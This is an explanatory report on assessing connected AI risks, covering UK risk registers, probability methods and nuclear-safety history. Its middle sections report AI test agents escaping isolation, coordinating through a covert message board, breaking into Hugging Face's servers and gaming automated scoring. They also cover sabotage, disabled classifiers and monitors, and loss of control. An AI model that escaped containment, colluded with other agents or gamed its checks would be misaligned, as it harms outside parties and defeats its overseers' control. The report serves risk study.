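### The reviews and the government's replies

In January 2021, the government commissioned the Royal Academy of Engineering to review its method. The academy reported that September and recommended a range of scenarios for every risk. It also advised the government to set priorities mainly by impact and by how well prepared the country is, rather than by likelihood, which assessors can't estimate confidently for every risk. It wanted departments to map the connections between risks together. In December 2021, a House of Lords committee argued in *Preparing for Extreme Risks* for more general resilience, so that the country would depend less on predicting the right emergency.

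In July 2024, Hallett endorsed much of the academy's advice. She recommended that the four governments of the United Kingdom move away from single reasonable worst-case scenarios. She said they should assess a wider range of scenarios for each kind of risk, analyse how different risks could combine to make an emergency worse, and consider how long-term risks interact with sudden ones.

The UK Government (2025) replied the following January. It agreed that planning should not rest on one worst case alone, and said its guidance already required departments to consider several scenarios. It had added an analysis of linked risks to its classified assessment in 2023 and was building a digital tool to show which effects would get worse if several risks happened at once. But it kept the reasonable worst case as the benchmark for developing general response capabilities.

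Change since then has been slow. The Cabinet Office's *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025) promised a review of the method from late 2025 and reported early work with the academy on a pilot to assess how well the country could respond to a broader range of scenarios. In *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), the Cabinet Office said the register still set out one reasonable worst case for each risk. Officials were still considering whether to use multiple scenarios, and the results of their review will take effect from 2027, about six years after the academy's report.

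The pandemic scenario has broadened to cover an unknown pathogen, and the Cabinet Office says that planning takes in all five routes of transmission. But the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, noted in its *Response to the National Risk Register 2023* (2023) that the scenario's rates of death and hospital admission still came from the influenza strategy of 2011. The current assumption about how many people fall ill also matches the influenza scenario of 2014.

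### Planning for common consequences

The best argument for planning for a single worst case is that different emergencies often have the same consequences. The UK government says it can't predict exactly how risks will unfold, so it keeps stockpiles and expert teams that would be useful whatever the cause. A flood, a cyber attack and a heatwave can all cut off a hospital's electricity, and a backup generator helps in every case. One demanding scenario may be enough to decide how many generators to buy.

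This works well for responding to an emergency, as long as the consequences are the same. Influenza and Covid-19 could both fill hospitals, so extra beds would have helped with either. Preventing the spread of a disease depends much more on how it is transmitted and how soon infected people show symptoms.

A company deciding whether to release an AI model is mainly concerned with preventing harm, and how to prevent it usually depends on the cause. A filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses won't stop a thief from copying the model's weights. Some measures, such as the ability to withdraw a model within minutes, help with many kinds of harm. A developer could reasonably use one severe scenario to plan its emergency response, but it would need a varied set to judge whether its safeguards were good enough for release.

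### Where AI appears in the register

AI has no entry of its own on the British matrix, because the government treats it as a chronic risk. CLTR objected in 2023 that AI could also cause sudden harm, for example by making accidents and cyber attacks worse. The government's 2025 *Chronic risks analysis* has a chapter on the use and capability of AI. The analysis describes the current state of each risk, how it might develop and which other risks it could affect, but gives no probabilities.

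The analysis also includes an exercise for organisations that want to combine risks. Participants pick several chronic risks, perhaps at random to find unexpected connections, and write short scenarios in which the risks meet. In the government's example, AI makes ransomware more common and more severe, while a shortage of skilled workers prevents companies from strengthening their defences. Participants keep the most challenging scenario, follow its consequences over 20 years or more and look for ways to reduce the harm. The exercise is a good way to discover how risks might compound, but it gives no estimate to compare with a limit on acceptable risk.

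In February 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the register already mentioned AI as a chronic risk, and that the science and technology department's separate AI risk register included loss-of-control scenarios. He did not say how that department scores them. The new edition, published in July, still described AI as a chronic risk.

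AI can still affect the matrix because the owners of acute risks must show how chronic risks make them worse. The UK government notes, for example, that AI can automate cyber attacks and make them easier to launch. But each owner looks at only one entry, and a change that affects many entries may be too small to move any of them into a higher scoring band. Suppose AI raises the likelihood of ten independent risks from 3% to 4.5% each. All ten stay in the 1–5% band, so their scores don't change, but the chance that at least one happens rises from 26% to 37%.

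The rule helps even less with loss of control. An owner can report that AI makes a cyber attack or a power failure more likely, because those events already have entries. A new kind of emergency caused by an AI system would have no entry to update and no owner to update it.

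## How do AI risks make one another worse?

One improvement in an AI model can raise several risks at once, and the increases can multiply. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) explains this with a common formula from national security:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is whoever might do harm, and their intentions and abilities. Vulnerability is the weakness they exploit, and consequence is the resulting damage. AI can affect all three by giving attackers more skill, making the systems they attack more complex and leaving less time to respond. If risk is the product of these factors and each rises by 50%, the risk becomes about 3.4 times as large (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5). Adding the three increases would make it only 2.5 times as large.

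The Federation treats the formula as a rule of thumb because the factors depend on one another. For example, when defenders fix an old weakness, attackers look for new targets. The formula also doesn't show how one risk leads to another. One AI risk can lead to another in at least five ways, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

### Abilities that complement one another

Most serious harms take several steps. Someone who wants to steal a company's data has to find a weakness, get in, reach the right computers and copy the files unnoticed. If each p is the chance of success at one step once the earlier steps have succeeded, then

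P(harm) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

In the earlier example, an attack with five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, succeeded about 3% of the time. If a new model raises the chance for one step to 70%, the attack succeeds 4.4% of the time. If it raises all five, the attack succeeds 16.8% of the time, over five times the original rate. Adding the five separate gains to the original rate would give only 9.4%, so an assessor who tests each ability alone could find five modest improvements and miss most of the increase.

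Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has tried this with a much longer sequence. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of a simulated break-in to a company network in three of ten attempts. If every step were equally hard, a 30% overall success rate would mean a success rate of about 96.3% at each step. Halving the failure rate at each step would raise the overall success rate to 55%. The institute stressed that it ran the test under controlled conditions and gave the model explicit instructions and access.

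A real case followed in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task by itself. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were working on a hacking test so hard that some of its tasks may have no solution. They were supposed to work alone, without internet access.

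The agents found a way to leave notes for one another in a shared software system, which became an improvised message board. They used it to exchange methods for reaching the internet, and then divided up the work. Over several days they got into dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained login details and a limited amount of private data. METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that investigated the incident at OpenAI's request, identified 70,000 messages and 1,200 agents that had used the board, about 700 of which took part in the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI did not find out for about a week.

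The agents had already found a way to produce the test answers by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked, so that they could make those answers look legitimate. The attack gained them nothing, since OpenAI's version of the scoring did not include the check they were trying to beat.

The attack required skill at finding weaknesses, persistence over several days and an ability to coordinate. Persistence mattered a great deal. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. OpenAI concluded that by pooling their work, the agents had become far more capable than any of them would have been alone.

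That effect can be large. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack requires three discoveries, and each of 1,200 agents has a 0.5% chance of making each one. If the agents can't communicate, a single agent has to make all three, and the chance that any of them will is about 0.015%. If they share everything, any agent can make each discovery for the whole group, and the chance of getting all three is over 99%. The real advantage would be smaller, because copies of one model tend to overlook the same things, but a developer that tested one agent at a time would not detect it.

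### Faster AI research

AI developers use their own models to write code and run experiments. If this speeds up research, the next model arrives sooner, and so does every danger that depends on its abilities. Suppose a dangerous ability is 24 months away and the safeguards against it will take 18 months to build, which leaves six months to spare. If AI doubles the pace of research on abilities but not on safeguards, the ability arrives after 12 months, six months before the safeguards. The other dangers on the risk register also move closer, even if their entries have not been updated.

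Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) shows how to estimate the impact of threats that cause harm by making other risks worse. Its example is sabotage, where an AI model tampers with the work of an organisation that uses it, for instance by altering the results of safety research. Sabotage may not hurt anyone directly, but Anthropic reasoned that if it made a global catastrophe 50% more likely, its expected harm would be about half that of the catastrophes themselves. If the catastrophes had an expected loss of £10 billion, sabotage would add £5 billion. The same reasoning applies to faster AI research. An assessor who scored only direct damage would rate the impact of either threat as very low.

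Anthropic also considered how its work might speed up its competitors. Other developers can train their models on Claude's answers, which Anthropic forbids but cannot entirely prevent. They can also benefit from leaks, or infer from Anthropic's models how to improve their own. Anthropic's commercial success attracts investment to the whole industry. A company with good safeguards may therefore help another build an equally dangerous model without such safeguards. Anthropic found these effects hard to measure but called them meaningful caveats to its conclusion that its models posed low risks.

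It is also unclear whether acceleration raises the overall risk. Anthropic's reasons for thinking it does are that researchers would have less time to study models before they became dangerous, developers less practice with safeguards, and governments less time to adapt. But acceleration might also reduce the risk by preserving democracies' lead over authoritarian states. It might mean that very advanced AI comes from today's training methods, which Anthropic considers less likely than others to produce dangerous goals. It might also mean that very advanced AI arrives before computing hardware is plentiful enough to allow even faster progress. A company that earns money from fast development has an interest in believing these reasons in favor of speed, and none of them is easy to test.

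Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that by August 2026, Claude was writing a large majority of the code that went into Anthropic's products. Anthropic judged that this made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

AISI's estimates show how quickly a safeguard plan can go out of date. The institute tracks the length of the cybersecurity tasks that AI models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025, it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. In February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over a year, the older figure implies growth of about 2.8 times and the newer one about 5.9 times, so a developer planning around the older figure would have prepared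 for less than half the growth. The estimates don't show that AI-assisted research caused the faster growth, since larger computing budgets could have had the same effect.

### Safeguards that fail together

Developers usually protect a model with several safeguards, so an attack succeeds only if all of them fail. If three safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1% of the time.

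A common-cause failure is one fault that defeats several safeguards at once. If a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a shared cause, that cause operates in 1% of all cases and defeats every safeguard. With q for the failure rate of each safeguard, β for the shared fraction of failures and n for the number of safeguards, the approximate result is

P(all fail) = βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

For three safeguards this is 0.01 + 0.09³, or about 1.1%, eleven times the figure for independent failures.

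| Safeguards, each failing 10% of the time | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |

A fourth safeguard makes hardly any difference when failures have a shared cause. With three safeguards, halving the fraction of failures that have a shared cause would reduce the chance of all three failing at once to about 0.6%. A developer should look for what its safeguards have in common before adding another one.

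Anthropic disclosed a failure of this kind in August 2026. The company uses classifiers, separate AI models that screen conversations, to block help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the blocking classifiers did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging that would have let reviewers find a problem later. The remaining safeguard was the vetting of contractors by outside vendors, and Anthropic acknowledged that many of these vendors could not have screened out a would-be attacker.

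Anthropic's February report listed classifiers, after-the-fact monitoring of conversations, and access controls as separate protections. On the contractor platforms, one setting disabled both the classifiers and the monitoring, so multiplying their failure rates would have given a meaningless estimate of the chance that both would fail. Anthropic also overlooked these platforms in its February assessment.

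Anthropic later had a Claude model search everything the contractors had typed. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the models. Staff read those 62, along with 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, but now thinks it more likely that it has similar gaps it doesn't know about. The results suggest that few contractors attempted anything dangerous, but this conclusion depends largely on one Claude model's ability to recognise misuse, because people read only 92 of the transcripts.

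The Hugging Face incident also had a common cause. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full hacking ability, so it ran the test without the filters that protect its public products. Its monitors, which read an agent's written reasoning for signs of trouble, were not running on that test either. The only safeguard left was the isolation of the test environment, and the agents got past it. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had already used what it knew about the incident to improve its monitors.

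Anthropic had left a similar gap in its own hacking tests. It began checking them on 23 July and stopped them all that day, after finding transcripts in which Claude may have reached the internet. Those tests had also run without the usual classifiers and monitoring, although the models had kept their safety training. When competitors test their models in similar ways, their safety records are not independent, so failures at both companies in the same few months are more likely than one would estimate from their separate records.

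Multiplying failure rates also requires knowing how a system can fail. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that engineers can assess a power grid by combining the known failure rates of its parts, but an AI system may discover ways to fail that nobody has included in the assessment. OpenAI had tested its isolated environment before the incident, but a barrier that stops ordinary software every time may not stop hundreds of agents searching it for flaws over several days.

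### More attackers and shared models

When millions of people can use a model, the amount of misuse depends on how many of them try, how often they try, how often an attempt works and how much the safeguards stop:

expected incidents = actors × attempts per actor × success rate × share not blocked

Suppose 1,000 people each attempt ten attacks a year, 1% of attempts would succeed without safeguards, and the safeguards let 10% of those through. The expected number of incidents is 1,000 × 10 × 0.01 × 0.1, or ten a year. If a better model doubles the number of people, the attempts each person makes and the success rate without safeguards, the expected number rises eightfold to 80. To bring it back to ten, the developer would have to cut the share that gets through the safeguards from 10% to 1.25%. The factors also increase one another, since successful attacks encourage more people to try.

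Anthropic's investigations of misuse suggest that several of these factors are rising. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) compared a year of real attacks that used AI with a standard catalogue of hacking techniques. Security analysts have traditionally judged how dangerous attackers are by their technical skill and range of techniques. Guru and colleagues found that these signs have become less reliable now that a model can do the technical work. In its September threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) added that the danger is present at every stage of an attack, because AI lets people work faster and against more targets with fewer resources.

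According to the news site Coin Insider, the mapping study found that Anthropic rated 33% of these attackers as medium risk or higher in the first half of the year and 56% in the second. The study covers only accounts that Anthropic had banned, so better detection of serious attackers could explain some of the rise. The percentages also don't show whether the total number of attackers grew.

Another danger arises when many systems rely on one model, because a single flaw can make them all fail together. Suppose 1,000 companies each use an AI agent that has a 1% chance of failing badly in a year. If the failures are independent, about ten companies will have one, and a year with 100 failures is practically impossible. If all the agents run on the same model and fail only because of a flaw in it, there is a 99% chance that none fail and a 1% chance that all 1,000 fail at once. The expected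 number of failures is ten in both cases, and each company would enter the same 1% risk in its risk register. Ten failures would be manageable, but 1,000 in one week could overwhelm the insurers and repair teams that all the companies rely on.

The best precedent is NotPetya, a piece of ordinary malicious software that spread automatically between connected computer systems in 2017 and caused disruption far beyond its original target. Copies of an AI model may not fail as uniformly. On the message board in the OpenAI incident, some agents recognised the attack as wrong and refused to join, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. But others dropped their objections when another agent posted a go-ahead. The attack went ahead even though around 500 of the 1,200 agents on the board stayed out of it.

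### Slow accumulation

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative AI risks. A decisive risk is a single overwhelming event, such as an AI system seizing control. In an accumulative risk, smaller harms weaken a society over years until it can't recover from a shock it would once have survived.

The earlier invented table of attacks on data infrastructure, for example, listed a 2% chance of a £2 billion loss and a 0.1% chance of a £40 billion loss. A country that can absorb a £2 billion loss faces a 0.1% chance of an attack it can't recover from. If years of lost skills, weaker public finances and dependence on a few suppliers leave it unable to absorb £2 billion, that chance rises to 2.1%, or 21 times as high. The scores stay the same because no attack has become more likely or more expensive.

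*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, applies similar reasoning to political power. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and customers. If AI takes over more of the work people do, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want, even if no AI system rebels. The effects could reinforce one another, since companies that need few workers could use their wealth to influence the laws that might restrain them.

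Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats gradual and sudden loss of control as separate risks. Chin also distinguishes risks that lead directly to harm from those that involve feedback and chain reactions. Chin considers traditional risk management suitable for direct risks, such as the use of AI to make a biological weapon, but risks that involve feedback need methods that examine the whole system. Assessing one scenario per risk therefore suits direct risks better than those that involve feedback.

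Evidence for slow loss of control is still limited, but Anthropic gave a small example in February. Most of its employees let Claude Code, its programming tool, make code changes and run simple commands without asking them. When the tool did ask, they would probably have approved a harmful command even if it was only crudely disguised as relevant. Anthropic explained that people had become less careful because nearly all the commands were harmless. Each employee saves time by checking less, but people then examine less of what the model does, even as it writes more of the company's code. A programming team is very different from a whole society, though, and its managers could quickly restore the checks.

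The main objection to theories of slow accumulation is that gradual change, unlike a sudden disaster, gives people time to notice a problem and correct it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the institutions that would have to correct it may come to depend on AI. The objection is stronger where someone regularly measures the change, for example by recording how much of the AI-written code a human has read.

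### When defenders gain too

The abilities that help attackers also help defenders. The Next Web reports that Project Glasswing, an Anthropic effort to find software flaws, discovered 10,000 critical ones in a month. Repairing a flaw removes it for every attacker at once, so defence also benefits from scale. In the formula for misuse, repairs that reduced the success rate to an eighth would cancel an eightfold increase from the other factors. But a repair protects an organisation only once it is installed, and finding flaws has become much faster than persuading thousands of organisations to update their software.

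Filters that reduce the share of attacks getting through can also slow down the people trying to stop an attack. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face's security team first responded to the intrusion with a model from a leading American developer, but the model's safeguards blocked the work. The team then used an open model from Z.ai, a Chinese company. Hugging Face's team and AI agents still detected and stopped the intrusion, according to OpenAI's first statement (2026), and Hugging Face announced it three days before OpenAI's security alert.

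One solution is to give trusted defenders a version with fewer restrictions, which OpenAI offered to Hugging Face after the incident. The British government has also been testing frontier models in its own cyber defence, as it describes in *When AI Leaves the Lab*.

Biological threats take longer to defend against than software flaws. A software company can send a repair to millions of computers in a day, but protecting people against a new virus means developing a vaccine, manufacturing it and persuading people to take it. The Federation of American Scientists cites polio as a success because vaccination greatly reduced the risk without eliminating the virus, but that campaign took decades. An assessor who counts on better defence should therefore estimate its effect separately for each kind of harm, including how long the defence takes to reach the people at risk.

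### Bottlenecks

Because the steps' probabilities multiply, one hard step can also keep a risk small. If an attack needs five steps and AI makes four of them certain to succeed, but the fifth still succeeds only 1% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 1% of the time. For a biological weapon, the hard step might be laboratory work that written advice can't replace.

Bottlenecks may also explain why Anthropic's research was not yet twice as fast when Claude was writing most of its code. If f is the fraction of the work that AI helps with and s is how many times faster it makes that part, then

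overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose writing code takes up half of a research project and AI makes it ten times faster. The whole project becomes only 1.8 times faster, and even instant coding would no more than double its speed, because the other half, such as choosing experiments and waiting for them to finish, would take as long as before. If AI could do 90% of the work ten times faster, however, the project would be 5.3 times faster. Because of such bottlenecks, AI can improve greatly for a long time with limited effect on the speed of research, which can then rise quickly once AI accelerates most of the work.

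There are signs of this in biology. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that its models could not significantly help expert teams make new kinds of biological or chemical weapons, and it rated the risk low because the models' abilities were limited. In August, according to The Next Web, it said that its models might now significantly help such teams, though the models could not yet replace scarce human experts.

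## How can scenarios that depend on one another be added up?

The simplest way to add up connected risks requires no knowledge of the connections. Suppose a developer lists three serious events, each with a 2% chance of happening in the next year. As with the ten routes to a cyber attack, the chance of at least one depends on the overlap: it is 2% if the events always happen together, 5.9% if they are independent and 6% if no two can happen in the same year. In general,

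largest single p ≤ P(at least one) ≤ sum of all the p's

These limits are called probability bounds, and they are sometimes enough to make a decision. A company that would accept a 10% chance of a serious event needs no further analysis, because the true figure can't be above 6%. With twenty such events, however, the bounds are 2% and 40%, so the same company couldn't tell whether the risk was acceptable.

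The chance that all three events happen is much more sensitive to how they are connected. It is 1 in 125,000 if they are independent (0.02³), but it can be as high as 2%, or 2,500 times as much.

Expected losses are easier to add, because their sum is the same however the events depend on one another. If each event costs £100 million, the total expected loss is £6 million whether the events always coincide or never do. Dependence leaves the average unchanged but makes very large losses more likely, as it does when companies all rely on one AI model.

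### When the harms interact

Expected losses stop adding up when harms interact. Take two events that each have a 2% chance and each cause a loss of 1, in billions of pounds, when they happen alone. If both happen, the loss is 50 instead of 2. An epidemic and a cyber attack on hospitals might interact in this way. The expected loss is then

p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + p₁₂ × (L₁₂ − L₁ − L₂)

where p₁₂ is the chance that both happen and L₁₂ is the loss if they do. With these figures, it is 0.04 + 48 × p₁₂.

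| How the events are connected | Chance of both | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| They never coincide (simple addition) | 0% | 0.04 |
| They are independent | 0.04% | 0.059 |
| The second happens in half the cases where the first does | 1% | 0.52 |
| They always happen together | 2% | 1.00 |

An assessor who added the two entries in a risk register would report 0.04. If the second event has a 50% chance once the first has happened, the true figure is thirteen times as high. Assuming that the events are independent barely corrects the estimate, because most of the increase comes from the dependence and the interaction together.

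An assessor who knows nothing about the dependence can still report that the expected loss is between 0.04 and 1. There may also be an easier question to answer. If the company's limit on expected loss is 0.3, the company only has to decide whether the second event would follow the first more than 27% of the time.

This works for one pair, but the 87 risks on the British register make 3,741 pairs and 105,995 groups of three, too many for anyone to estimate a joint probability for each. Engineers instead describe how the events come about and calculate the joint probabilities from that description. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reviews the main methods and suggests how to adapt them to AI.

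### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with something going wrong and follows what could happen next. In an invented example, an intruder has a 10% chance of getting into an AI company's network this year. The company's monitoring misses 10% of intruders. Only a download limit can then stop the intruder from copying the model's weights. The limit normally fails 20% of the time, but 60% of the time when the monitoring has failed, because an intruder who can switch off one can often switch off the other. The chance of theft is 10% × 10% × 60%, or 0.6%. An analyst who used the normal failure rate would get 0.2%.

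An event tree requires the starting event and its probability, the order in which the safeguards act, and the probability that each safeguard fails given what has already happened. These conditional probabilities account for dependence. The main drawback is the tree's size, because each yes-or-no question can double the number of paths, so ten questions can produce 1,024.

A fault tree works backwards from a failure to its causes. It could show why the monitoring misses 10% of intruders. Any one of the causes joined by OR is enough to produce the failure, while causes joined by AND must all occur. Suppose the monitoring fails if someone has switched off the logs (4%), OR if an analyst misses the alert (20%) AND the automatic backup alert also fails (30%). If the missed alert and the backup failure are independent, the probability of both is 6%. Combining this with the 4% chance that the logs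 are off gives 9.8%, slightly under 10% because the logs can be off when both alerts fail.

The assessor has to supply every basic cause, its probability and the way the causes combine. The assessor can then use the fault tree to find the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest sets of causes that are enough to produce the failure. In this example, the failure occurs if the logs fail, or if the analyst and the backup alert both fail. A set with only one cause deserves attention first, because nothing else has to go wrong. A cause that appears in the fault trees of two safeguards could make both fail together.

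### Networks, simulation and copulas

A Bayesian network is better suited to a cause with several effects. It is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a table of probabilities for each event. Suppose there is a 5% chance that criminals find a reliable way around a model's filters. If they do, a wave of fraud and a wave of ransomware each have an 80% chance. If they don't, each has a 5% chance. The two waves have no other connection.

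Each wave then has an overall chance of 8.75%. The network gives a 3.4% chance of both, compared with 0.8% if they were independent. If the fraud wave happens, the network's estimate that criminals have beaten the filters rises from 5% to 46%, and its estimate for the ransomware wave rises from 8.75% to 39%. A company could then tighten its filters before a second wave.

A network needs a diagram of what causes what, and the probability of each event under every combination of its direct causes. An event with five yes-or-no causes needs 32 probabilities. Touzet and colleagues warn that the diagram is a strong assumption and can be difficult to validate.

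Monte Carlo simulation accounts for uncertainty in the inputs to a tree or network. A computer runs the tree or network thousands of times, each time drawing a random value for every uncertain input, and records how much harm results. Plotting the share of runs that reach or exceed each level of harm gives an exceedance curve. The analyst has to supply a probability distribution for every uncertain input and specify which inputs are correlated.

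That last input is easy to get wrong. Suppose a company runs two copies of one filter, and the filter's failure rate is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, for an average of 10%. If the computer draws a separate rate for each copy, both copies fail in 1% of runs. But copies of the same filter should share a rate, in which case both fail in 1.8% of runs, even if their failures are otherwise independent.

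Copulas are useful when losses tend to move together but nobody can say exactly why. A copula is a function that joins separate loss distributions into a joint one:

F(x, y) = C(F₁(x), F₂(y))

F₁ and F₂ each give the chance that one loss stays at or below a certain level, and F gives the chance that both do. Calculating F requires the distribution of each loss, the type of copula and the strength of the connection between the losses.

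The type of copula matters most for disasters. Suppose two risks each have a 1% chance of a terrible year. If they are independent, the chance that both have one in the same year is 0.01%. The most common copula, based on the normal distribution, gives about 0.13% when the correlation is 0.5. Other copulas with the same correlation can more than double that, because they make extreme losses more likely to coincide. Data from ordinary years provide little evidence about which type is right.

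Touzet and colleagues reproduce six levels of risk analysis from the engineer Elisabeth Paté-Cornell. From lowest to highest, they are naming the hazard, a worst case, a plausible upper bound, a single best estimate, a full risk curve and the family of curves that Kaplan and Garrick wanted. A British register entry is near the plausible upper bound. An analyst can use trees, networks and simulations to reach the highest level if the inputs are good enough.

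### Reducing a curve to one number

Boards can't easily compare whole curves, so banks often use value at risk. The 95% value at risk is the smallest loss that a company has at least a 95% chance of not exceeding. Conditional value at risk is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases.

In the example below, each of two risks has a 4% chance of costing £100 million and otherwise costs nothing.

| | Expected loss | Value at risk (95%) | Conditional value at risk (95%) |
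|---|---|---|---|
| One risk alone | £4 million | £0 | £80 million |
| Both, independent | £8 million | £100 million | £103 million |
| Both, always together | £8 million | £0 | £160 million |

A single risk with a 4% chance of losing £100 million has a value at risk of zero, because there is a 96% chance of losing nothing. Two such risks, if independent, have a 7.8% chance of at least one loss, which raises value at risk to £100 million. Combining them therefore appears to create a danger that neither had alone. If the two always happen together, value at risk returns to zero, even though the company has a 4% chance of losing £200 million. Value at risk is thus lower for the more dangerous pair.

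Conditional value at risk ranks the pairs correctly, and its value for a combination is never higher than the sum of the values for its parts. For a single risk, it is £80 million, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, made up of the 4% of all cases that lose £100 million and another 1% that lose nothing.

The difference matters for frontier AI because most of the feared catastrophes are much less likely than 5%. Adding a 0.1% chance of a £40 billion loss might leave value at risk unchanged, but it would raise conditional value at risk by up to £800 million. However, calculating conditional value at risk requires estimating the size of losses beyond the cut-off, where there is the least evidence.

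### From a measurement to a verdict

Measuring a risk doesn't determine whether it is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues treat that judgement as a separate stage, which they call risk evaluation. The rule a company chooses at this stage can reverse the result. In this invented comparison of two models, each figure is a risk divided by the company's limit for it, so a figure above 1 means the risk is over the limit.

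| | Cyber attack | Biological weapon | Loss of control | Sum | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| Model B | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

A weighted sum favours model B if all three risks count equally. It accounts for accumulation, since every added risk raises the total. But someone has to choose the weights, and if biological weapons counted six times as much as the other risks, model A would have the lower total, 7.2 against 7.4. The sum also leaves out interactions between risks unless the analyst adds a term for each combination that matters.

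Judging each model by its worst single risk favours model A. This rule needs no weights and is easy to explain, but a company could add ten more risks of 0.9 to model A and the rule would still favour it.

Under a veto, any risk over its limit blocks the release, so model A passes and model B fails. This prevents a company from excusing an unacceptable danger by pointing to low scores elsewhere. Ziosi and colleagues cite a safety goal of this kind, "no single failure shall cause loss of life". But neither that goal nor a veto on single risks covers two failures at once. The result of a veto also depends on how the developer divides up the list of risks, because splitting model B's biological risk into two entries of 0.6 would let the model pass.

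Offsetting subtracts the harm a model prevents. If model B helped defenders prevent cyber attacks that would have scored 1.0 on this scale, its total would fall to 0.4. This is reasonable when the harms are similar, the same people benefit and the benefit is about as certain as the harm. It is much harder to justify for catastrophes. A model that prevents £100 million of fraud a year but adds a 0.1% yearly chance of a £50 billion disaster has a net expected benefit of £50 million a year, but preventing fraud would not help a society that the disaster had ruined.

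No single rule handles every problem, so it makes more sense to limit each severe risk, limit the total, and check separately for dangerous combinations. Touzet and colleagues found a similar mixture in nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, which all combine firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events with probabilistic estimates of the remaining risk. AI developers would struggle to provide such guarantees, because nobody can yet explain a model's behaviour from its design.

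### How nuclear safety moved from one accident to many

Nuclear engineers developed many of these methods because planning for a few chosen accidents was no longer enough. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes how American regulators originally required a plant to withstand a set of "design basis accidents". Engineers often called the most severe of these the "maximum credible accident", which for a water-cooled reactor was usually a sudden break in the largest cooling pipe.

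In 1957, a government laboratory estimated that if a reactor's cooling and containment building both failed, 3,400 people would die and the damage would reach $7 billion. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, said the probability was exceedingly low but could not calculate it. An update in the mid-1960s raised the estimate to perhaps 45,000 deaths because reactors had grown. One attempt to estimate probabilities implied that 1,000 reactors might have two major accidents a year. Another was so optimistic that even its most pessimistic estimate implied that a reactor running since the age of the dinosaurs might have had one accident. The commission did not publish the update until 1973, when a threatened lawsuit forced it to.

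In 1966, experts realised that the molten core of a large reactor might break through the containment building. Regulators could no longer assume that the building would hold in every accident, so they had to argue that a severe accident was very unlikely. In 1967, the British engineer F. R. Farmer proposed that they assess a whole range of accidents. He drew a limit line on a graph of probability against radioactive release and made it stricter for large releases because he believed the public feared one large accident more than many small ones.

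Dependence between failures soon became a practical problem. General Electric, which built reactors, claimed that a reactor had less than a one in 400 trillion chance of failing to shut down after a routine disturbance. Experts in three countries put the chance between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. General Electric probably got such a small figure by multiplying failure rates as if they were independent. In West Germany, a single manufacturing defect had already disabled a reactor's shutdown relays.

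The debate led regulators to set an informal goal of one in a million for the total probability of a major accident, and one in ten million for any single scenario. The two limits are consistent only if no more than ten scenarios are near the single-scenario limit, and nobody had yet counted the scenarios.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400), published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 1975, was the first full attempt to count such scenarios. The Atomic Energy Commission began the study in 1972, and the NRC had just taken over its role as nuclear power regulator. Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led a team of about 60 people who spent three years and $4 million analysing two reactors.

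The team had planned to rely mainly on fault trees, but these did not work well for long sequences in which one safety system affected another. It therefore used event trees to lay out thousands of possible accidents, and fault trees to estimate how often each safety system would fail. Recorded failure rates for pumps, valves and other parts came from many industries and often varied by a factor of ten or more. The team gave each failure rate a range and used Monte Carlo simulation to calculate how these ranges affected the results.

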